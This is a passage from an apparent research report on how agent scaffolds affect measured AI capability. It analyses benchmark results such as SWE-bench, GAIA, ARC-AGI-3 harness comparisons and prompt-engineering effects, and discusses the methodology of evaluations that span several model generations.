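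METR's major update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential, but models were still weaker where success depends on judgement.

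In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

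Scaffolds will be harder to compare on such tasks too. Jurkovic could find his scoring faults by checking runs with suspiciously low scores for a correct answer, but an evaluation design or an argument has no single correct answer. Human graders are also slower and more expensive than a program, so an evaluator can afford fewer runs and will miss larger differences between scaffolds. Scaffolds may also add less on these tasks. Triframe depends on a model picking the best of several proposals, and a model that is poor at judging open-ended work may choose badly however many proposals it has. If so, extra proposals could help less than better information or a person's advice, neither of which the February comparison tested.

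## Whether the gain from scaffolding shrinks as models improve

METR's comparison of product scaffolds covered only two models, too few to show whether scaffolding adds less to stronger ones. Other researchers have since tested larger groups of models in several scaffolds each. Their results conflict, partly because most of them report the spread between the best and worst scaffold, which can be wide because one scaffold helps or because another does harm. The dispute between absorption and headroom is about how much a good scaffold improves on a plain one, and that gain is often much smaller than the spread.

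### The narrowing range on SWE-bench

The gain from scaffolding seems to be shrinking on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Figures attributed to the survey by Guo and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. They put the newer Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 between 73.2% and 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

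Some narrowing is unavoidable, since no score can exceed 100%. Log-odds correct for this. For a success rate p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ln(0.536/0.464) − ln(0.336/0.664) ≈ 0.83

Claude Opus 4 and 4.5: ln(0.776/0.224) − ln(0.732/0.268) ≈ 0.24

The range shrank by a factor of about 3.5 on this scale, compared with 4.5 in percentage points. A gain of 0.83 on this scale would have taken the newer models from 73.2% to about 86%. The ceiling alone would therefore have cut the range from 20 points to 13, and something else must explain the rest of the decrease.

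Absorption is one possible explanation, but the second range mixes two models. If the lower score belongs to Opus 4 and the higher one to Opus 4.5, some or all of the 4.4-point difference may come from the better model, and the figures would be weak evidence about scaffolds. A range also depends on how many scaffolds people tried and how bad the worst one was. Developers had more time to discard poor designs before the newer models came out, which would narrow the range even if a good scaffold still outperformed a plain one by as much as before.

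Even the older model's range is uncertain. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds, about 1.5 times 0.83. These figures are a reason to suspect that the gain shrinks, but testing this requires running every model in the same scaffolds.

### A prediction that failed on GAIA

Starace designed his study of general-assistant tasks to test whether the gain from scaffolding shrinks as models improve. He preregistered it, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before he collected any data. One prediction was that performance would differ less between scaffolds for the most capable models than for mid-tier models.

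He used 53 questions from the easiest level of the GAIA benchmark and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. The questions require an agent to find information on the web, read files or run code. The plain scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second scaffold, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh context. Each run used one model for all the roles.

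The table gives success rates on the harder questions, excluding attempts that a software defect cut short. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
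| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's prediction failed. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest spread in the study, at 28 points. Its spread was also the largest in log-odds, at about 1.4 compared with 1.2 for Haiku. A statistical test found that scaffold effects differed between models by more than chance would explain. On the easier questions, the Claude models did follow his prediction, with spreads of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

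Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of the two structured scaffolds. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt. The scaffold with a rater averaged 9 calls and 3,100 tokens, and the one that planned first used even less. When a tool returned an error, ReAct still reached a correct answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two.

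The gain over ReAct doesn't rise steadily with capability either. With the models in order of their ReAct scores, the better structured scaffold added 19, 22, 28, 17 and 6 points. A scaffold may help most when a model is good enough to follow its procedures but not good enough to do without them. However, five models are too few to establish this pattern, and a model that happened to do badly with ReAct would seem to gain more from the alternatives for that reason alone.

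### How far the 28 points can be trusted

The largest gap, Opus 4.7's on the harder questions, is 28 points, or 14 if attempts affected by a software defect count as failures. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's published software could not read. The defect affected 314 attempts, all in the two structured scaffolds.

The true gap is probably somewhere in between. The error appeared in runs where the testing software had already removed web addresses from the context, which suggests that the runs were long and the questions difficult. Excluding those runs would overstate the performance of the structured scaffolds. If Opus would have solved half of the 43 attempts lost to the error in the scaffold with a rater, the gap would be about 22 points.

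The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a more serious problem for the conclusion about shrinkage. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the tools as well as the structure of the loop, and that only the comparison between the two structured scaffolds is clean.

On the harder questions, the two structured scaffolds differ by 26 points for Haiku, about 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Nearly all of the gap for Opus is between ReAct and these two scaffolds, which use different tools from ReAct, so better search may explain much of it. When the tools were the same, the choice of structure made little difference for the two stronger Claude models, which is close to what he originally predicted. Gemini was an exception, scoring 11 points higher when it planned first.

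Haiku's 26-point spread should also be interpreted with care. Much of it comes from planning first, which lowered Haiku's score below its ReAct result. The 19 points Haiku gained from the scaffold with a rater are a better measure of how much good scaffolding helps a weak model.

Starace had also planned to let the models use their built-in reasoning, but he switched it off to keep costs predictable. This puts the absorption view at a disadvantage, because that view relies on the model's own reasoning to replace the scaffold's work. The gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on. Finally, the three Claude models differ mainly in size and price and are not successive generations. The study is good evidence that changing the scaffold and tools can make a large difference to a strong 2026 model, but weak evidence about whether that difference shrinks as models improve.

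### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard can show

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a research group at Princeton University, covers far more models. Its nine benchmarks test tasks including web browsing, customer service and scientific programming, and it records accuracy and cost. It typically runs a model in both a general scaffold and one associated with the benchmark.

Gundlach and colleagues used data from 18 of its models to test whether the model or the scaffold explains more of the variation in performance. They first predicted each result, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

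The regression takes cost into account, so a scaffold that reaches the same accuracy much more cheaply counts as better. In the strongest cases, which are not typical, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that other technical progress cuts such costs by a factor of about 10 a year, so the switch would be worth roughly two years of that progress.

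The method is also slightly biased towards scaffolds, because most of them appear on only one benchmark and the regression can fit each scaffold's effect there. But it has to give each model a single effect across all benchmarks, even if the model is good at programming and poor at browsing.

The effect of a scaffold often depended on the model. On GAIA, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another in one of the two GAIA scaffolds had only about a 58% chance of also beating it in the other. But on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, a scaffold that had models debug their own code consistently made them more accurate and cheaper to run.

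There is too little data over time to show whether gains shrink. Gundlach and colleagues also measured every gain against one general scaffold, and they note that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A bigger gain on one benchmark may therefore mean that the general scaffold suited that benchmark badly. The specialised scaffolds may also be tuned too closely to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

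### Splitting the variation

In October 2026, a second team, Hardy, Azam and colleagues, used a different method to analyse the same leaderboard in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They took 29,923 runs with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, and split the variation in success into parts due to the task, the model, the scaffold and combinations of these.

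Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found about even odds that scaffolds differed more than models in overall strength. They did not adjust for cost, which is probably one reason scaffolds stand out less in their results than in the earlier analysis. They estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affected which tasks an agent solved more than changing the model did. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores and still bring out different abilities. An evaluator who compares only the totals would conclude that the scaffold hardly matters, which could be a bad mistake if the tasks that changed were the dangerous ones.

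They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks its entries, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models underneath, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would do little to close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can rise only to

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds]

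Here V(model) is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, and V(model × scaffold) is the variation from some models suiting some scaffolds better. If the two are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. On the real benchmarks, unlimited similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the ranking of the models is from one scaffold to another. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is from almost zero to 0.58.

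The high figure for CORE-Bench Hard seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the order of models there tended to reverse between the benchmark's own scaffold and Claude Code. This is probably because Claude Code was paired with Claude models, which are a small part of the 34 models on that benchmark, so their order can change without much effect on the overall order.

A split like this shows that models benefit unequally from a scaffold, but not whether stronger models benefit less. Hardy and colleagues point out that reliability falls when the models in a ranking are close in ability. If the leading models converge in ability, the choice of scaffold can decide more of their rankings even as the gain from scaffolding shrinks for each.

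### Small differences near the top of a coding benchmark

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI found the clearest sign that the choice of scaffold makes little difference for strong models. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a coding benchmark, leaving 642, and then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

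| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Spread in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.7 |

Inkling, the weakest of the three models, has by far the largest spread across scaffolds. Its spread is about eight times GLM-5.3's in points but only about three times in log-odds, so the ceiling on scores accounts for much of the contrast. Inkling was still the most sensitive to the scaffold on a set of 51 hard tasks, which leaves more room below the ceiling. It solved between 21 and 32 of them, depending on the scaffold, while Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44.

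Yet most of Inkling's spread comes from its poor results in Pi. On these tasks, moving from the plainest scaffold to the best one added only 1.7 points for Inkling, 0.9 for GLM-5.3 and 0.2 for Kimi K3. A bad scaffold lowered the weakest model's score more than the others'. METR had seen something similar with GPT-4, whose score fell sharply in two popular open-source agents. An evaluator who runs a weak model in only one scaffold is therefore at more risk from picking a bad scaffold than from missing an excellent one.

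Dan and colleagues also found that differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in results, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The scaffold matters far less here than on the Princeton leaderboard, probably because all three are general coding scaffolds and the models already solve nearly all the tasks. A pipeline that generated many solutions and selected the best might have given a different result on the hard tasks.

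The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Runs were limited to 50 minutes but had no token limit. A tight token limit would probably have turned some of Kimi K3's difference in token use into a difference in accuracy. Two careful evaluators who set different token limits could therefore disagree about whether scaffolds matter for the same model.

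The comparison had some smaller faults. In 13 runs, the grader crashed because Pi or OpenCode had led the agent to build software with a different version of a tool than the grader used. None of these runs used Inkling in Pi, so the crashes don't explain that pairing's low score. The comparison also left out the leading closed models, which ran in only one scaffold each. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code, so testing it in a second scaffold could have revealed almost nothing.

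### Larger effects on everyday tasks

The scaffold apparently matters more for stronger models on a newer benchmark, *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal tasks such as handling bills and appointments using emails, calendars and spreadsheets. Between 7 and 20 November 2026, its researchers ran 12 models in five scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The researchers left out only one combination of a DeepSeek model with Hermes, which would have required changes to Hermes.

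*AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, says that the choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but that the scaffold mattered more for powerful models than for weaker ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the Pi scaffold and lost to it with Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts with Pi and 38.1% with Claude Code, a difference of about 0.7 in log-odds.

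This is evidence against a general rule that strong models make scaffolds unimportant. The models were new and ran with reasoning on. Agents from leading developers failed more than a third of their attempts, so scores were low enough for differences to show, unlike on the coding benchmark.

This doesn't show that better scaffolds add more to better models. A weak model that fails most tasks in every scaffold will show little difference between them. This floor effect, the reverse of a ceiling effect, could make scaffolds seem to matter more as models improve from a low starting point. The researchers also ran each scaffold as shipped, with its own tools, so some of the spread may come from running one company's model in another company's product. That lowers the score without showing that the higher-scoring scaffold contributed anything special. UA.News gives no figures for how the effect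 changed with model strength, so the claim that scaffolds play a larger role with stronger models is tentative until checked against the full results.

### How the answer varies by kind of task

The evidence that the gain shrinks is strongest for self-contained coding tasks with automatic tests. Strong models now reach similar scores in several general scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold mainly affects how many tokens they use. On tasks that involve searching the web or working through someone's messages and files, a strong model's scores can still differ by 15 points or more between scaffolds, although an unknown part of that gap comes from differences in the tools provided. The largest gains came from specialised systems, namely Incalmo and the contest pipelines that select among thousands of programs.

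Training may explain this pattern. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors themselves. They don't expect the scaffold to disappear, however. Coding is well suited to such training because a program can grade millions of attempts. As the Medprompt results suggested, training is less likely to replace tools that fetch new information or rules that choose among many answers.

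Strong models can need less scaffolding for familiar tasks and still gain a lot from it on unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who has measured a small gain on coding tasks has little reason to assume an equally small gain on network attacks or laboratory work, where developers may have trained the model less and the right tools may matter more.

### What a study across generations would need

None of these comparisons follows one developer's models through several generations, which is what the dispute most needs. A good study would take four or five successive models of similar rank from the same company and run each of them in three scaffolds:

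- a plain scaffold that stays the same throughout
- a bespoke scaffold built for the oldest model, also left unchanged
- a new bespoke scaffold for each model, built with the same amount of engineering time on a separate set of practice tasks.

The old bespoke scaffold would show how quickly a particular design goes out of date, and the new ones would show whether good scaffolding still helps in general.

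*Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line work, has part of this design. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes tests of 13 models in a common scaffold and in the developer's preferred scaffold where one was available. Even the common scaffold needed adjusting for two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6. The researchers changed when it summarised earlier text, because it had been doing so too late to leave room for another turn. A study over generations would need to set a rule for such repairs before it began. Otherwise the researchers might repair the scaffold more thoroughly for the models that interested them most.

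Researchers should give all the scaffolds the same basic tools, unless they are testing the tools themselves, and let models reason as they do in normal use. They should run every combination of model and scaffold at several token budgets. The tasks must be easy enough that the oldest model solves some, but hard enough to leave the newest room to improve.

They could then fit a model of the form

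log-odds of success = task + a × generation + b × scaffold + c × (generation × scaffold)

where "scaffold" is 0 for the plain one and 1 for the new bespoke one. The coefficient b is the scaffold's gain for the oldest model, at generation 0, and c is the change in that gain with each generation. If b is positive, a negative c means shrinkage, a value near zero means a steady gain, and a positive c means growth. The result should also be reported in points, because a constant gain in log-odds can correspond to very few extra successes near the ceiling.

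Measuring c takes a lot of data. With one attempt per task and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the change in gain between two models is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks and the four scores are treated as independent. That is about 11 points for 86 tasks, the number in the harder part of the GAIA study, and 4 points for 642 tasks. Repeating attempts and using the same tasks for every score would reduce the error, but on a small benchmark a fall in the gain from 20 points to 10 could still easily go undetected.

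A single custom scaffold might suit one generation of models unusually well, and testing on more tasks would not fix that. Several independent teams should each build their own scaffold for every model. That would be expensive, but they could limit the cost by testing only a few kinds of task where a wrong answer about scaffolding would matter most.

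## When a common scaffold holds a newer model back

The study across generations sketched above would run every model in one fixed, plain scaffold, which works only if that scaffold suits old and new models about equally well. Results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, cast doubt on this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's plain scaffold and 99.9% in one that handled the model's memory differently.

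### The games and the scoring

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces ARC Prize's successor to ARC-AGI-2, a set of games played on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. Each turn, the model receives the current grid and replies with one action: a key press, a click on a cell or an undo. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to find out what each key does and what ends the level. Later levels combine what it learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

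Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The score compares the model's number of actions with theirs. For each level the model completes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score.

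Because of the squaring, a model that forgets its first results and has to repeat every experiment once loses three-quarters of its points for that level.

### What the plain scaffold kept

ARC Prize originally described its official scores as using no harness. It says it aims to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It argues that a system with that ability would not need task-specific help. But some software still has to pass the grids to the model and determine what information from earlier turns the model receives. ARC Prize now calls this software the Standard harness.

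The instructions tell the model that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so it can leave notes for itself in the reply. However, recent models do much of their reasoning privately before they reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

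The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids. One level of a public game takes about 50 actions, so even an efficient player could lose the record of how the level began.

ARC Prize had good reason to keep the scaffold plain. Before the launch, it had researchers build scaffolds around three public games, then tested those scaffolds on the whole public set. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scaffolds are not a useful way to measure progress, because their success does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

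The paper also concludes that the way models received the games was not what limited them, since the right handcrafted strategy could succeed through the same interface. This second conclusion is less secure because the Duke scaffold let the model search its own history with Python code. We would also expect that scaffold to succeed if poor memory was a large part of the problem.

### OpenAI's two settings

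GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's researchers looked through its attempts and then changed two settings in the service through which outside software calls the model, known as an application programming interface (API):

- Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so that it can consult earlier plans and conclusions on later turns.
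- Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, where the official scaffold would delete its oldest part.

On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

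OpenAI ran this experiment and had an interest in the result. It also reports no score for either setting alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But both settings are features that OpenAI already uses in ChatGPT and Codex, and neither contains anything about the games, so this change is very different from using a scaffold designed around three of the games.

The result was easy to misread because The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% on the public games with the official 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy describes them as harder. In the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the 38.3% may well overstate its performance relative to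 Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a cleaner comparison on the semi-private games, testing Astra with the Standard harness and with its Provider Adapter harness, which retains private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each of six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
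|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures are each scaffold's best result, at different effort levels. With both scaffolds at the same level, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". ARC Prize's policy is to publish single runs rather than averages, so the small differences between the adapter's scores probably mean little.

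Extra computation can't explain the gap, because runs with the adapter used less computation at every level. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Most of the gap probably comes from games that Astra never finished in the Standard harness. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six levels, there were 480 in total. Given its score with the adapter, Astra must have finished nearly all the semi-private games in that setup, so it presumably left more than half of the 480 unfinished in the Standard harness.

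### The score with no reasoning effort

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, highlights the bottom row of the table, where the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" beat the best Standard result by 34 points. The 96.7% figure matches ARC Prize's table.

This row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If "none" turns off private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, yet the score still rose by more than 61 points. Compaction would then have to account for most of that gain. Alternatively, the model may still produce some hidden reasoning at "none". ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately, which would be the obvious next experiment.

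In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because the scaffold keeps the model's replies but discards its private reasoning, and the model writes more of its thinking into the reply when reasoning is off. Comparing the notes at the two settings could test this. If this explanation is right, the scaffold caused a setting meant to improve the model's performance to reduce it.

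### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch, listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in a single row. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings to "better match real-world performance", but does not mention that the other two scores came from the Standard harness. TNW gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated OpenAI's comparison without a caveat.

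| Semi-private games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The difference in the launch table therefore has two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

About 40% of the apparent jump between the models comes from changing the scaffold. The exact share depends on the empty cell, because the calculation could also start by moving GPT-5.6 Sol to the adapter. The nearest available figure is OpenAI's own 25-point gain on the public games.

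Here the newer model had the more helpful scaffold, which made its advance look larger. This is the opposite of the error in the o1-ioi comparison, where the older model had the more helpful scaffold and the newer model's advance looked smaller.

Even the 54.9 points may not all reflect better general reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the benchmark's actual games, but Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The same caution applies to Astra, which came out after Opus 5.

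### Equal treatment or normal use

ARC Prize wants readers to be able to compare companies. If every model gets the same minimal interface, a difference in scores can't come from one company's better memory software. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this interface. OpenAI wants the test to match how people use its models. It trains and deploys them with earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions that match neither training nor deployment.

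The two sides are closer than this suggests. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, in his reply to the July experiment, ruled out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general API settings available to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels.

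An identical interface can affect models unequally. Discarding private reasoning makes a model trained to reason privately perform much worse, but hardly affects one that writes its reasoning into the reply. There is also a dispute about whether the interface was identical. According to The Decoder, it concerns whether ARC Prize called OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

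ARC Prize's testing policy offers some support for OpenAI's position, because it aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure. A human player remembers why she made her last move, and retained reasoning gives a model something similar. The argument doesn't extend to letting a model write its own search program, since the human testers had no scratch pad or programming tools.

OpenAI's approach also has a drawback. If each company supplies its own memory features, a gap between two companies' scores may come from a better summariser rather than a better model. This matters less when comparing successive models from one company, as long as they all get the same features. ARC Prize has published no adapter result for Opus 5, so Astra's lead of about 32 points over it is known only for the Standard harness. With each company's own features, the lead could be much smaller or larger.

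### Whether retained reasoning belongs to the model

Both settings are part of the scaffold as this report defines it. They control which earlier text the model sees, and an evaluator can switch them on or off without changing the model.

ARC Prize's original rules gave models no tools but allowed anything a company ran behind its own API, because outsiders can't see what happens there. Under such a rule, software counts as scaffold if the evaluator runs it and as part of the model if the developer does. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will move from scaffolds into models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

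This is a problem for the absorption view. A scaffold can seem to become unnecessary because training has taught the model to do the same work, or because the company has moved the scaffolding software behind its API. Outside users can't tell which happened, because a plain request gets a better answer either way, but the model itself has improved only in the first case. The distinction matters most for models that anyone can download, since anyone running one without the company's service would have to rebuild whatever ran behind the API.

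There is a stronger case for counting retained reasoning as part of the model than for counting compaction. The model produced the retained text and was trained to rely on it, and an outside evaluator can't recreate it because the company keeps it hidden. Compaction is an extra step that produces a summary, and an evaluator could write a different version of that step. For a published score, stating the exact settings matters more than whether either feature is called part of the model.

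Those settings will keep changing. At Astra's launch, OpenAI also announced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a conversation, because repeated summaries can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. The adapter's memory may soon be outdated too. It has almost no room to improve on these games, but it could hold a later model back on longer work.

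### The Strands claim for Claude Opus 5

Strands Agents' company post *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gain. It reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's open-source toolkit for building agents, and compares this result with the model's official score of 30.16%.

The scaffold saves each grid as text and adds it to a log file. Opus 5 can search the log, run commands and write Python scripts before it submits a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts over the whole test. The published code starts a fresh agent for each round, so the model keeps none of its earlier reasoning and relies on files it can search for memory.

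The post mentions 25 games without naming the set. The public set has 25 games, so these were almost certainly the public ones, whereas the official 30.16% comes from the semi-private set. The two scores therefore differ in games as well as scaffold. The post mentions no outside verification. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because scaffold designers can study those games in advance. It has shown how easily that can inflate a score. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness" at 95.3% on the public games.

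Strands describes the scaffold as the same minimal one that developers use in production. The tools are ordinary, but the code follows a design called PRO-LONG, whose creators helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before launch. It is hard to know how much of that design reflects experience with these games. Memory and programming tools alone are also not enough for a high score. In May 2026, before Opus 5 came out, ARC Prize adapted the general agent OpenClaw to the public games with both, and it scored 5.2%.

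The 99.95% is best treated as an unverified company claim about public games. It still gives reason to doubt that 30% is near Opus 5's limit, especially since Strands has published the code for others to check. ARC Prize sometimes verifies exceptional open-source entries on the semi-private games, and a run there would test whether the gain carries over to games the scaffold's designers haven't seen.

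### Instructions that turned into a handicap

The Standard harness held Astra back by leaving out something the model relied on. A scaffold can also hold a newer model back by including too many instructions. Khan (2025), an independent researcher, calls this the "Prompting Inversion" in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. He tested three OpenAI models on school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using three prompts. The first was the question alone, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third, which he calls "Sculpting", also required the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

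| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The rules seem to have stopped GPT-4o from overcomplicating problems. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number of guests to account for absences and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting the absences twice. With the rules, it multiplied once and got the right answer.

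Following the same rules led GPT-5 to make new mistakes. In one problem, a phone was "two times older" than another, and GPT-5 added twice the other phone's age to that age, although the phrase means double in ordinary English. In another, a girl sold lemonade on Tuesday "at the same price" as on Monday, and GPT-5 called the question ambiguous. It answered both correctly with the simpler prompt.

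The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 solved 31 fewer out of 1,317 with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt. This 2.4-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. But GPT-5 did exactly as well with the rules as with the question alone, so the rules only cancelled the benefit of asking it to think step by step.

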